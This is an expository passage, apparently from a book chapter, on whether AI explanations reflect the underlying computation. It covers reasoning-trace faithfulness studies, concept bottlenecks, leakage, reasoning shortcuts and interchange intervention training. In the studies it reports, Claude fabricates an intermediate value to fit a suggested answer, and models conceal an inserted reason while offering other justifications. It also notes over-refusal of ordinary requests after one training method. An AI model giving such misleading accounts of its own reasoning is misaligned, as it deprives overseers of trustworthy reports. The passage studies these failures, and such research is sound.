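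Anthropic suggests that the mismatch comes from the way the model learned. The next-word loss rewards the model for predicting "95" after "36 + 59 =", however it calculates the sum. It also rewards the model for predicting how people explain addition, and they usually describe carrying. The loss doesn't require the explanation to depend on the calculation, so the model can learn to add in one way and explain addition in another, much as the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment chose stockings by position but explained their choice by the knit.

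### Rules of thumb inside the model

Earlier work had found that language models do arithmetic in unfamiliar ways. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models that answered problems such as 226 − 68 without writing any steps. They used interchange interventions, running a model on one input while replacing part of its internal state with the state from another input. For example, they ran Llama 3 8B on "226 − 68 =", replaced the activity of one component with its activity on "21 + 17 =", and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. The components that mattered most accounted for 96% of the model's performance on arithmetic. In the middle and later layers, about 200 units per layer, or 1.5%, were enough.

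Most of these units followed simple rules of thumb, or heuristics. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the probability of answers in that range. Others respond to other patterns in the numbers. The answer 158 becomes the most probable because many units each raise its probability slightly, though none singles it out. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and distinguish it from both a general procedure and memorising every sum. They classed 91% of the most important units as heuristics. The classification was fairly generous, since a unit qualified if the problems that activated it overlapped by more than 60% with those its rule covered.

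Models also use rules of thumb to compare measurements. To decide whether 110 cm is longer than 1.2 m, a person would normally convert both to the same unit. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested whether seven language models do something similar. If the numbers are $r_1$ and $r_2$ and the sizes of their units are $s_1$ and $s_2$, the right answer depends on

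$$\text{margin} = \log_{10}\frac{r_1}{r_2} + \log_{10}\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

The first quantity is larger if the margin is positive. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the margin is 1.96 − 2, or −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer. The models did well when the margin was far from zero and made many errors near it.

A model that converted both lengths imprecisely would also make errors when the lengths were close, so Sasaki and colleagues checked which cues best predicted the models' preferences between metric lengths that differed by a factor of less than about 1.6. For Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, two crude cues, which number was larger and which unit was larger, accounted for 76% of the variation in its preferences. The two lengths on a common scale accounted for less than 4%. In the example, the first cue favours 110 cm and the second favours 1.2 m, so the model's answer depends mainly on which cue has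 more weight. Changing the parts of the internal state that track these cues also shifted the answers more than changing parts that track the alternatives. But these models had to answer immediately, and a model that writes out the conversion may compare the lengths differently.

### Whether teaching a procedure installs it

Training a model on a human method might make the model use it. Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026), in *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, tried this with GASING, an Indonesian way of teaching arithmetic that works from left to right. To add 36 and 59, a pupil first adds 3 and 5 to get 8. The pupil then adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes the 5 after the 8, and raises the 8 to 9. This order suits a language model, which also writes from left to right, whereas in the usual method the first digit may depend on a carry from digits further right.

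The researchers trained a model with 86 million weights from scratch on 90,000 problems with written GASING solutions. The problems used numbers of up to three digits and made up less than 5% of all possible ones. To check whether the model was following the procedure, they blocked its attention to an earlier step while it wrote a later one. If the later step depends on the earlier one, this should raise the loss more than blocking an unrelated step.

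The model passed this test when it could solve less than 10% of the problems. It already used the right earlier steps, but many of its single-digit results were wrong. As those results improved, its accuracy rose to about 60%, and it finished above 80% on problems that were not in the training data. The right digit also became easier to read from the model's last layers just before the model wrote it. Lumbantobing and Situngkir compare this to a practised pupil recalling that 6 + 9 is 15 without counting.

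Teaching a model a human procedure can give it the procedure's overall structure, at least if the model is small and writes out every step, but the model still finds its own way of doing each step. The blocking test shows which earlier text a step depends on, but not how the model combines that text. A model that can describe a procedure may not use it when it answers directly. Claude could describe carrying, but it seems not to have carried when it added 36 and 59. To make a model's hidden steps follow a human method, researchers have to train its internal states as well as its text.

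### Traces that shape answers and accounts that leave them out

When a model writes a reasoning trace before its answer, the trace can be part of the computation. It can still mislead a reader, because something else may determine the answer. Even if the trace does determine the answer, the model may describe the trace inaccurately when someone later asks for an explanation.

Anthropic's researchers found a trace that did not produce the answer. They gave Claude a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that a person had got 4. Claude cannot easily calculate that cosine, but it wrote that the value was 0.8. Its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards, dividing the suggested answer by 5. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the trace changed to fit. In a similar problem that needed only the square root of 64, Claude calculated 8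 whatever answer they suggested.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the other failure in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They wrote 50 requests for lists in which models almost always include a particular item, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. At the start of the model's trace, they inserted a sentence giving a reason to leave that item out, and let the model continue as though it had written the sentence itself. Some reasons were extreme, such as that Einstein was human and the writer hated humans, while others were plausible, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name. The researchers then asked the model why it had not mentioned the item.

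The table shows how often three models still named the item, and how often they acknowledged the inserted reason when asked. Without an inserted reason, they named the item more than 99% of the time.

| | Still named the item: extreme reason | Still named the item: plausible reason | Acknowledged the extreme reason | Acknowledged the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% | 44% | 5% | 35% |
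| Qwen3-235B | 8% | 7% | 18% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% | 14% | 1% | 14% |

The trace clearly shaped the answers, although a sentence that researchers insert may have more influence than one the model would write. When asked about the omission, the models often gave respectable reasons unrelated to the inserted sentence, such as wanting a variety of scientific fields. Unlike the shoppers, who may have had no access to what influenced them, these models had been given the reason in writing. Qwen3-235B could evidently still use it when asked, since it acknowledged the plausible reasons 71% of the time. It acknowledged the extreme ones much less often. In a smaller test, the researchers put the sentence in the user's message instead, and the model attributed the omission to the user's request.

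The rates of acknowledgement are probably too low, for two reasons. An answer counted only if it both gave the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own. Also, there was a follow-up question for each of the 30,000 altered traces, so some questions seem to have asked about an item that the model had named. The second problem matters most for DeepSeek-R1 with plausible reasons. It left out the item only 56% of the time, so its 35% acknowledgement rate could be as high as 63% if only real omissions were counted. Correcting for this makes almost no difference to Qwen3-8B's 1%.

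### Right answers from invalid traces

A trace can also be an invalid derivation, even when the answer is right. This is hard to measure in ordinary text, so *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial school maths problems in which a program can check every step. The program tests whether the trace follows the required format, whether its arithmetic is right, and whether each step uses the quantities the problem calls for.

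In one problem, a marsh has 21 manatees, each with 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut). To find the number of organs in each manatee, the trace should add the glands to the ilea. If it added the number of manatees to the ilea instead, the total would be the same, but the step would make no sense.

The researchers trained a small language model only on valid traces for problems with up to 15 operations, then tested it on longer problems. It made 4,096 attempts at each length.

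| Operations | Correct answers | Share of correct answers with invalid traces |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, just over half of these invalid traces had the right format and correct arithmetic, so a reader could find the fault only by comparing them with the problem. Some of the correct answers were luck, but probably not all. The answers are whole numbers from 0 to 22, and always answering 0 would be right about 15% of the time. In 2,470 of the attempts at this length, the trace was invalid, the answer was wrong, or both. The model still answered correctly in 750 of these, or 30%, about twice the rate for always answering 0.

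An invalid trace can still be faithful. A model that adds manatees to ilea in its trace may have done the same in its computation, and Puduppully and colleagues stress that they did not measure faithfulness. Models they trained on traces from other problems give a stronger example of answers that don't depend on the trace. One of these models got 82% of the problems within the training range right, mostly shorter ones, even though every trace it wrote was about the wrong quantities. A model that wrote no trace got 88%, so the mismatched traces seem to have contributed nothing.

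The form of a trace can mislead too. A trace with no unnecessary steps may reflect the model's training examples more than any decision about what to calculate. Earlier researchers noticed that models trained on these problems calculate only the quantities they need, and took this as evidence of planning, but the training traces also contained only the necessary steps. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that calculated everything in the problem, only 40% of its own traces for 15-operation problems were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the original model.

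The most capable models also increasingly solve hard problems without a visible reasoning trace, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

### Training a model's rules and behaviour to agree

If ordinary training does not connect a model's explanations to its behaviour, another kind of training might. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, ask a model for a general statement about its behaviour, such as how it handles requests that encourage discrimination. Separately, they give it a request of that kind. The loss is

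$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(e, b)\big]$$

where $e$ is the explanation, $b$ is the behaviour, and $\phi$ is a score for how well the explanation predicts the behaviour. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many samples. The model produces $e$ without seeing $b$, and $b$ without seeing $e$, so it cannot raise the score by copying. Training can change the explanations to fit the behaviour, change the behaviour to fit the explanations, or do both.

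In a test where explanations could be scored exactly, a model learned to imitate 100 imaginary coins, each with its own probability of landing heads. It also learned to state that probability for 50 of them. For the other 50, it could produce flips at suitable rates but could not state the probabilities well. The researchers then trained its explanations to fit its own flips for 40 of those coins and tested it on the last 10. This training raised the $R^2$ between the stated probabilities and the model's flips from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always stating the average. A model given the true probabilities of the other 90 coins reached 0.62, so training explanations to match behaviour worked about as well as providing the right answers.

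The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B to describe when it would refuse a request. Another model read these rules and wrote new requests that Llama should refuse or accept under them, and a panel of language models judged whether Llama's responses followed the rules. Before training, Llama refused 36% of the requests that its rules implied it would refuse. After training on explanations, it refused 92% of them and accepted 99% of those it should accept. Llama's responses also matched its rules more often in two categories of request that the researchers had left out of training, one of which was hate speech.

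Changing the behaviour instead made the model safer. On a standard set of harmful requests, the share that succeeded fell from 15% to 0.5%. But refusals of ordinary requests rose from 1% to 10%, and the model's rules predicted its behaviour on borderline requests less accurately. Pres and colleagues attribute this to the rules, which stayed vague because training had changed only the responses. In early versions, the model often stated the rule "be safe" in every situation, which is easy to agree with but predicts very little. To prevent this, the researchers had to ask for specific rules and add other rewards. They did not test requests designed to break the rules, and they expect the method to miss rare behaviour.

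### Reasoning from principles supplied by the user

Companies may want a model to follow different principles when it gives medical advice than when it teaches children. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, trained models to apply whatever written principles accompany a request. The model drafts a response, criticises the draft against the principles, and revises it if necessary. It first learns this format from examples written largely by a stronger model. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for revisions that another language model rates above the draft, and for drafts at least as good as the original model's responses. Each training request comes with a different selection of principles, so learning one fixed set is not enough.

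The researchers tested five models on 16 principles that had not appeared in training. A language model judged which of two responses followed the principles better. When the original models were given the same principles in their instructions, the judge chose the trained models' responses over theirs in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons. When the original models were also told to criticise and revise their drafts, the trained models won 66.8% to 86.9% of comparisons. The trained models usually won on medical and financial principles too, though on finance one model won only slightly more than half of its comparisons with its original version. In a smaller check by human judges, the majority preferred the trained models' responses in about 85% of comparisons.

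Some of the advantage came from revising more often. In cases where both versions revised their drafts, the trained models won 55% to 83% of comparisons, and for two of the five models the result could have been due to chance. The judge also compared only the responses, and a good response does not show that the criticism led to the revision. Bell and colleagues accept that the final response may not be faithful to the reasoning before it. Changing the criticism and checking whether the revision changes too, as Hao and colleagues did with traces and answers, would test this more directly.

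Agreement between explanations and behaviour is useful for predicting what a model will do, but it is weaker than a match in computation. Claude's account of adding 36 and 59 would do well under a score like the one in Self-CTRL, because the carrying method gives 95, and gives the model's answer to every other sum that the model gets right. Training on that score would therefore not correct the account. To distinguish the carrying method from the one the model actually uses, a researcher would need sums on which the two give different answers, or an intervention on the model's internal state. If Claude really carried a 1, removing it should change the answer from 95 to 85.

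## Building human concepts and rules into the network

Claude's account of carrying a 1 could be false because its answer did not depend on the account. Some networks are designed to prevent this by making the explanation a step in the computation. They first predict concepts that people have named, then compute the answer from those predictions alone, so a person can change a concept and see whether the answer changes. The best-known design is the concept bottleneck, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020.

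### From a photograph to concepts to a species

Suppose the task is to name the species of a bird in a photograph. The first part of the network gives a score between 0 and 1 to each concept on a list, such as "black crown" or "hooked bill". The second part, often a single layer, calculates the species from these scores. The training data therefore need a label for every concept in every photograph, as well as the species. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, gives the usual loss, which in simplified form is

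$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda \sum_{j} L_{\text{concept } j}$$

The first term penalises wrong species predictions, and the second sums the penalties for wrong concept predictions. This loss resembles the one for training on highlights. But importance scores only describe a network's computation, whereas the final layer here predicts the species from the concept scores alone.

Researchers train the two parts in one of three ways:

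- Independently. The final layer learns from the true concepts, and the concept scores play no part in its training.
- Sequentially. The first part learns to predict the concepts, and the final layer then learns from its scores.
- Jointly. Both parts learn at once from the whole loss, so mistakes about the species also change how the network scores the concepts.

If the network gives "black crown" a score of 0.2 and a person can see that the crown is black, the person can change the score to 1, and the final layer recalculates the species. In the standard design, this doesn't change the other scores, although birds with a black crown usually have a black throat too. Park's version takes such connections into account. Suppose the network gives equal probability to a bird being mostly black or mostly brown, and that 90% of mostly black birds have a black crown and 90% have a black throat, while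 each feature appears in only 10% of mostly brown birds. Once a person confirms the black crown, the probability that the bird is mostly black rises to 0.9, and the probability of a black throat rises from 0.5 to 0.82. On CUB, a standard collection of bird photographs, Park's version named the species correctly 72.4% of the time without human corrections, compared with 67.5% for an ordinary concept bottleneck.

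### What corrections are worth

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, tested corrections on pictures of invented robots, whose type depends on some of their body parts. A black-box network identified the type 88% of the time. A concept bottleneck with the right seven concepts was 84.5% accurate without corrections and 91.8% accurate when a perfect corrector could fix one uncertain concept per robot. Fixing all the uncertain concepts improved accuracy very little beyond that.

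People who sometimes get concepts wrong should make fewer corrections. With a simulated expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time, accuracy was 88.6% after at most one correction but 86.0% after all of them, presumably because the later corrections often replaced right values with wrong ones. A language model that was also right about 80% of the time was much less useful. Most of its errors were about whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

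Corrections cannot supply a concept that is missing from the list. In another test, the list contained only the six types of foot that appeared in the training pictures, and 40% of the test robots had other types. Even after a perfect corrector had fixed everything on the list, the network was right about only 77% of those robots, compared with 92% of the rest.

Knowledge that people build into the final layer can also do harm. The researchers prevented this layer from giving knees a negative weight, which a practitioner might think sensible because both types of robot can have knees. But the true weight was negative. The restriction raised accuracy before corrections because the network was bad at detecting knees and the final layer no longer used those predictions. However, correcting every concept then added only 1 or 2 points instead of about 8. Someone who checked only the accuracy before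 corrections would have accepted a change that removed most of the benefit of human help.

In a second task, networks checked pictures of completed Sudoku boards. The concepts were the 27 rows, columns and blocks, each of which must contain every digit once. The networks had to be 99% accurate on the boards they decided and leave the rest to a person. The black-box network decided only 2.6% of the boards, while four kinds of concept model decided 53% to 80%. Skirzyński and colleagues think the task was easier for the concept models because they learned the 27 checks separately from the rule that combines them. The concept models also had 27 extra labels for each board. Their advantage shrank when the pictures were blurrier. Each check became only a few percentage points less accurate, but the share of boards with at least one wrong check rose from a quarter to more than half, and the models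 decided only 35% to 59% of the boards.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a concept prediction carries information beyond what the concept means. Suppose a network has to tell crows from ravens, in equal numbers, and its only concept is "black wings". Both birds have black wings, so the true concept value is always 1 and can't support better than 50% accuracy. But a jointly trained network might score ravens' wings at 0.9 and crows' at 0.7. Both scores count as "yes", and the lower one looks like ordinary uncertainty. The final layer can then predict "raven" whenever the score is above 0.8 and be right every time, using a difference unrelated to wing colour.

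The joint loss encourages the network to score the two birds differently. If it scored both at 0.9, the average concept penalty would be 0.11 and the answer penalty 0.69. Lowering the score for crows to 0.7 raises the concept penalty to 0.23, but the answer penalty can then fall almost to zero. The total loss goes down unless λ is above about 5.5, and a smaller gap between the scores would raise the concept penalty even less.

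Leakage can also cause a network to make a mistake after a user gives it correct information. If a user confirms that a crow's wings are black, the score for black wings rises from 0.7 to 1, and the network then misclassifies the bird as a raven.

Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure leakage by surplus accuracy:

$$\Lambda = \max(A_{\text{predicted}} - A_{\text{best}},\ 0)$$

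Here $A_{\text{predicted}}$ is the network's accuracy with its predicted concepts, and $A_{\text{best}}$ is the highest accuracy achievable with the true concepts. For the crows and ravens, Λ is 1 − 0.5, or 0.5. The formula does not suit networks with a side channel (extra units designed to carry information outside the concepts), since these can legitimately be more accurate than the concepts alone allow.

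Two other measures use mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which is how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines them like this, with $\hat{C}_i$ for the network's representation of a concept, $C_i$ for the true concept and $Y$ for the answer:

$$\text{task leakage: } I(\hat{C}_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y) \qquad \text{inter-concept leakage: } I(\hat{C}_i;C_j) > I(C_i;C_j)$$

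Telling the two birds apart takes one bit of information. The true wing colour provides none of it, while the score for black wings provides all of it, so there is one bit of task leakage. If we add a second concept, "wedge-shaped tail", which ravens have and crows lack, the score for black wings also indicates the tail's shape, so there is inter-concept leakage as well. But the true concepts are now enough to identify every bird, so the surplus accuracy is zero despite the leakage. The information measures would detect this leakage, but researchers can only estimate them, because real concept representations are usually continuous and often consist of many numbers.

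### A bottleneck in name only

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage comes from the standard loss. The loss requires each concept's unit to contain enough information to predict the concept, but allows it to contain other information too. A unit could even encode the whole photograph and still satisfy the loss.

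They propose a third term that penalises information the concept does not account for. For a yes-or-no concept, it amounts to

$$\gamma \sum_j (z_j - t_j)^2$$

where $z_j$ is the unit's value before it becomes a score, and the target $t_j$ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The wings of crows and ravens have the same target, so the term pushes their values together. It also tells a user what value to enter when correcting a concept. The standard design has no natural value for this, since a score of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite $z_j$. In practice, developers use a value near the top or bottom of the range that the unit normally produces.

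A simpler remedy is to pass only 0s and 1s to the final layer. Park's results suggest that this reduces accuracy only slightly if the list of concepts is good. Accuracy fell from 67.5% to 67.3% on birds, and from 39.3% to 38.0% on a harder task with 100 kinds of object.

Some recent designs hardly use the meaning of their concepts. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that score concepts with the help of a model trained on images and text, so that people don't have to label them. These networks were more than 85% accurate at recognising 100 kinds of object even when the "concepts" were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. Each concept score was a weighted sum of the image's features, and the answer was a weighted sum of the scores. The answer was therefore also a weighted sum of the features, so with enough concepts the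 final layer can work regardless of what they mean. Tapli and colleagues add a nonlinear step before the concept scores, which stops the two layers from reducing to one.

Skirzyński and colleagues exposed this kind of dependence on exact scores. When another model had labelled the robots' concepts, correcting every uncertain concept lowered the bottleneck's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. To find out why, they rounded the network's own scores to yes or no. Rounding did not change its answer on any concept, but accuracy fell by a similar amount. The final layer must have been relying on differences between scores that stood for the same answer, as in the example of the crows and ravens.

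### The case for allowing leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A network whose list lacks "scales" will not reliably identify reptiles, and nobody can foresee every concept that a task will need. In one experiment on birds with a list of only 22 concepts, a network trained independently, to keep leakage low, named 47.6% of species correctly. A network with 500 unlabelled units added to the 22 concepts reached 73.3% and predicted the concepts almost as well.

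Such networks often ignore corrections, since they can get the answer from the unlabelled units. Espinosa Zarlenga prevents this with an additional loss, the usual answer penalty calculated with every concept set to its true value. This trains the final layer to use the corrected concepts and the unlabelled units to supply whatever the concepts leave out. With this loss, the leaky network improved when given corrections. The concepts with its five largest weights for each species included, on average, 4.3 of the five that mattered most in the low-leakage network. Two low-leakage networks trained from different starting points shared 4.5, while a leaky network without the additional loss shared only 2.0 with the low-leakage network.

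This makes a good case for leaky networks where people want accuracy and the ability to make corrections, but it is less convincing as evidence that the networks reason with human concepts. The comparison covers only the largest weights, and 500 smaller weights can together outweigh five large ones. Since both networks predicted the 22 concepts about equally well, most of the extra 26 points must come from units that nobody has named. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that the same list also only partly explains the answers of a low-leakage network, which is much less accurate.

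Extra information does not always make up for a missing concept, either. Skirzyński and colleagues used the robots with unfamiliar feet to test three designs that let information bypass the concepts. Even with perfect corrections, none of the designs beat the black-box network.

### Networks that must obey a given rule

The final layer of a concept bottleneck learns how the concepts determine the answer. If people already know the rule, they can program it in instead. Researchers call such systems neuro-symbolic, because a neural network predicts the concepts and symbolic logic derives the answer. Bench-Capon's networks had the opposite task of inferring the rule from the facts and verdict of each case.

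Labelling concepts is expensive, so developers usually train these systems on the answers alone. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use the example of a car that has to stop if its camera shows a red light or a pedestrian. The training data are pictures labelled "stop" or "go". One common method calculates the probability of an answer $y$ by adding up the probabilities of all the combinations of concepts, $c$, for which the rule gives that answer:

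$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c \,:\, \text{rule}(c) = y} p(c \mid x)$$

If the network gives a red light a probability of 0.9 and a pedestrian 0.2, the probability is 0.72 for a red light alone, 0.02 for a pedestrian alone and 0.18 for both. Under a rule to stop for either one, the probability of "stop" is the total, 0.92. Other methods only penalize the network for breaking the rule during training, so the finished network may still break it.

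Suppose the network has swapped the two concepts, so that it gives the red light a probability of 0.2 and the pedestrian 0.9. The probability of "stop" is still 0.92. The table shows what happens in every situation, first under the ordinary rule and then under a rule for ambulances, which may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians.

| In view | Swapped network reports | Ordinary rule, either network | Emergency rule, correct network | Emergency rule, swapped network |
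|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light | Pedestrian | Stop | Go | Stop |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop | Stop | Go |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop | Stop |

The swapped network makes every decision correctly under the ordinary rule. More data or cleaner labels would not reveal the mistake, because the correct network would give the same answers. Bench-Capon could find better training cases, but no picture labelled "stop" or "go" can help here. The emergency rule does reveal the swap, because an ambulance with this network would drive on when a pedestrian was in its path.

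The swap also makes the network's explanations wrong. When the car stops for a pedestrian, the network reports a red light. The report is accurate about the computation, since the unit labelled "red light" did produce the decision, but false about the street. Similarly, an engineer might prove that the car always stops when the network detects a pedestrian. The proof would be valid, but because the labels are swapped, it would actually show that the car stops when the network detects a red light. Marconato and colleagues accept that the swap doesn't matter to someone who only wants correct decisions under the original rule.

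### Counting reasoning shortcuts

A network takes a reasoning shortcut when it satisfies a given rule and gets the right answers while assigning the wrong meanings to the rule's concepts. To define this formally, let $g$ be the true concepts in a picture, $\alpha(g)$ the concepts that the network predicts for such pictures, and $\beta$ the rule that turns concepts into an answer. Leaving aside uncertain predictions, a mapping $\alpha$ that the network is able to learn is a reasoning shortcut if

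$$\alpha(g) \neq g \text{ for some } g, \quad \text{but} \quad \beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data.}$$

The definition lets us count the shortcuts. In the driving example, only one combination of concepts means "go", so the network has to get that one right. Three combinations mean "stop", and for each of these the network can report any of the three. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings that always lead to the right decision, of which 26 are shortcuts. The swap is one, and reporting only a red light whenever a stop is required is another.

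Marconato and colleagues also explain that most kinds of neuro-symbolic network must have learned the right concepts if they fit unlimited data perfectly, provided that the count is zero, each picture determines its concepts, and each set of concepts determines one answer. They say it is hard to estimate how often shortcuts occur in real applications, but researchers have found them in many standard tests.

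Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, trace shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, meaning changes to the concepts that leave every rule satisfied. Suppose a network has sorted handwritten digits into four groups, A, B, C and D, and must match the groups to the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The correct match is A = 0, B = 1, C = 2, D = 3, but the only rules given are A + D = 3 and B + C = 3. A can be any of the four digits, which determines D, and B can then be either of the remaining two, which determines C. Eight assignments therefore satisfy both rules, and the seven incorrect ones are shortcuts.

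One labelled example showing that B is 1 also determines C. A could still be either 0 or 3, and a second label determines which. In general, with $r$ possible concepts and $k$ shortcuts, at least $\log_r(k+1)$ labels are needed, rounded up. Here that is $\log_4 8 = 1.5$, or two labels. In the worst case, people have to label every group whose meaning is in doubt.

Checking that no two concepts can be swapped is not enough to rule out shortcuts. Suppose the rules require only that each of three groups has a digit one higher than the group before, with 0 following 2. The digits could then be 0, 1, 2 or 1, 2, 0 or 2, 0, 1. Rotating all three digits breaks no rule, even though swapping any two does.

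### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy for shortcuts is to label concepts, and the number of labels needed depends heavily on the task. Takemura and colleagues wrote a program that looks for shortcuts and removes them by fixing the meaning of one output at a time. In four tasks with handwritten digits, fixing one or two outputs was enough. In BDD-OIA, a driving task with 21 outputs, the program found at least 10,000 shortcuts and had to fix all 21 outputs. However, it used only a few artificial examples of the driving rules, and a full set of training data might rule out many of those shortcuts. The program failed on a second driving task with 21 outputs, which is hard to explain because fixing every output should leave only one possible assignment of meanings.

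Another remedy is to train on several tasks at once, because a shortcut then has to work for all of them. If each driving picture came with the right decision under both the ordinary rule and the emergency rule, the network could no longer swap red lights and pedestrians, because only a red light alone would mean "stop" under the first rule and "go" under the second. The number of shortcuts would fall from 26 to 3, all of which confuse a pedestrian alone with a pedestrian and a red light together. This method requires a second set of answers, and someone has to think of a task that separates the right concepts.

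The design of the network can reduce the number of possible shortcuts without extra labels. Marconato and colleagues consider a rule for whether two binary digits differ. A network that processes both digits together has 15 possible shortcuts. If it has to process each digit separately, in the same way, the only shortcut left is to mistake every 0 for a 1 and every 1 for a 0. But this works only when the input divides neatly into parts, which a street scene does not.

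Prototypes make a few labels go further. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) describe the method in a paper whose title, like that of Ross and colleagues' 2017 paper, begins *Right for the Right Reasons*. The network turns each picture into a point in space. The prototype for a concept is the average position of its labelled examples, and the probability of the concept depends on the distance $d_c$ between the picture and that prototype:

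$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{-d_c^2}}{\sum_{c'} e^{-d_{c'}^2}}$$

If two possible concepts are at squared distances of 1 and 3, the nearer one gets a probability of 0.88. Training still rewards the network for satisfying the rule, but each adjustment now also depends on how similar the picture is to the labelled examples. An ordinary network doesn't make this comparison when it learns from unlabelled pictures.

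With a single labelled example of each concept, the average F1 for concepts rose from 4% to 96% on a task with handwritten digits, and from 25% to 94% on one with patterns of shapes. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also report improvements on BDD-OIA. Their analysis of why prototypes remove shortcuts assumes that the network places pictures of the same concept close together. This is easier with handwritten digits than with pedestrians, who may be in daylight or half hidden behind a car at night.

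## Training internal states to follow a human causal model

The driving network that mixed up red lights and pedestrians made every decision correctly. Someone who can recognise a red light could expose its mistake by changing its internal state. They would run the network on an empty street and on a street with only a red light, then copy the value of the "red light" unit from the second run into the first. A correct network would output "stop". The mixed-up network would still output "go", because its "red light" unit responds to pedestrians and neither street has one.

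Swaps like this are called interchange interventions. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) made them part of training. Its method, interchange intervention training, trains chosen units of an ordinary network to behave like the variables in a human account of the task, without needing a special layer for concepts.

### From a human account to a training signal

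The teacher's way of multiplying 17 by 24 can illustrate the steps:

1. Write the human account as a causal model. Here it has one variable for 17 × 20 = 340, another for 17 × 4 = 68, and a third for their sum.
2. Assign each variable a place in the network, such as a group of units in a middle layer.
3. Choose two inputs, a base and a source. Run the network on the source, then run it on the base with the source's state copied into the units for one variable.
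4. Make the same swap in the causal model. If the base is 17 × 24 and the source is 12 × 35, the first product changes from 340 to 360, so the output is 360 + 68 = 428.
5. Train the network to output 428 too.

The number 428 is not the answer to either problem. A network that halves and doubles can get 408 for the base, but it has no 340 to replace, so it can't produce 428 the way the causal model does. Training on many such swaps should push the network towards the teacher's method.

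For a variable $V$, the loss is

$$L = \sum_{b,\,s} \ell\big(C_{V \leftarrow s}(b),\; N_{V \leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

where $b$ is the base and $s$ is the source. $C_{V \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the causal model's output for the base when $V$ has its value from the source, and $N_{V \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output after the matching swap. The function $\ell$ is usually the ordinary penalty for a wrong answer. A swapped output depends on both runs, so each training step adjusts the layers before the swap twice, once for how they processed the base and once for how they processed the source.

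Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the causal model give the same output. For $n$ possible inputs, it is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{b,\,s} \mathbb{1}\big[C_{V \leftarrow s}(b) = N_{V \leftarrow s}(b)\big]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they differ. Most tasks have far too many pairs to try, so researchers test a random sample.

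If the accuracy is 100%, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that correctly predicts what happens when someone alters the matching parts. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, compare this to the way weather scientists group a huge number of small variables into a few large ones. A training loss of zero on every pair guarantees 100% accuracy, because no term in the sum can be negative, so each must be zero. Accuracy can reach 100% before the loss reaches zero, because the network only has to give the right output the highest probability, even if that probability is below 1.

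### A network that computes AND

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network that should output "true" only if both of its inputs are true. Each input is 1 for true or 0 for false. The network has two internal units. The first unit is 0.45 times the first input plus 0.05 times the second. The second unit is 0.05 times the first input plus 0.5 times the second. The network outputs "true" if the two units add up to more than 1.

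| Inputs | First unit | Second unit | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, true | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 | True |
| True, false | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | False |
| False, true | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 | False |
| False, false | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |

All four answers are right. The causal model has one variable for whether the first input is true and another for whether the second is, and the researchers matched these to the two units. The four input combinations make 16 pairs of base and source. Each pair allows a swap of either variable, so there are 32 possible swaps.

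Suppose the base is "false, true" and the source is "true, false". If we copy the first variable from the source, both variables are true and the causal model's output is "true". In the network, the same swap gives a total of 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95, so the output is "false". The network and the causal model disagree on 6 of the 32 swaps, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 81.25%.

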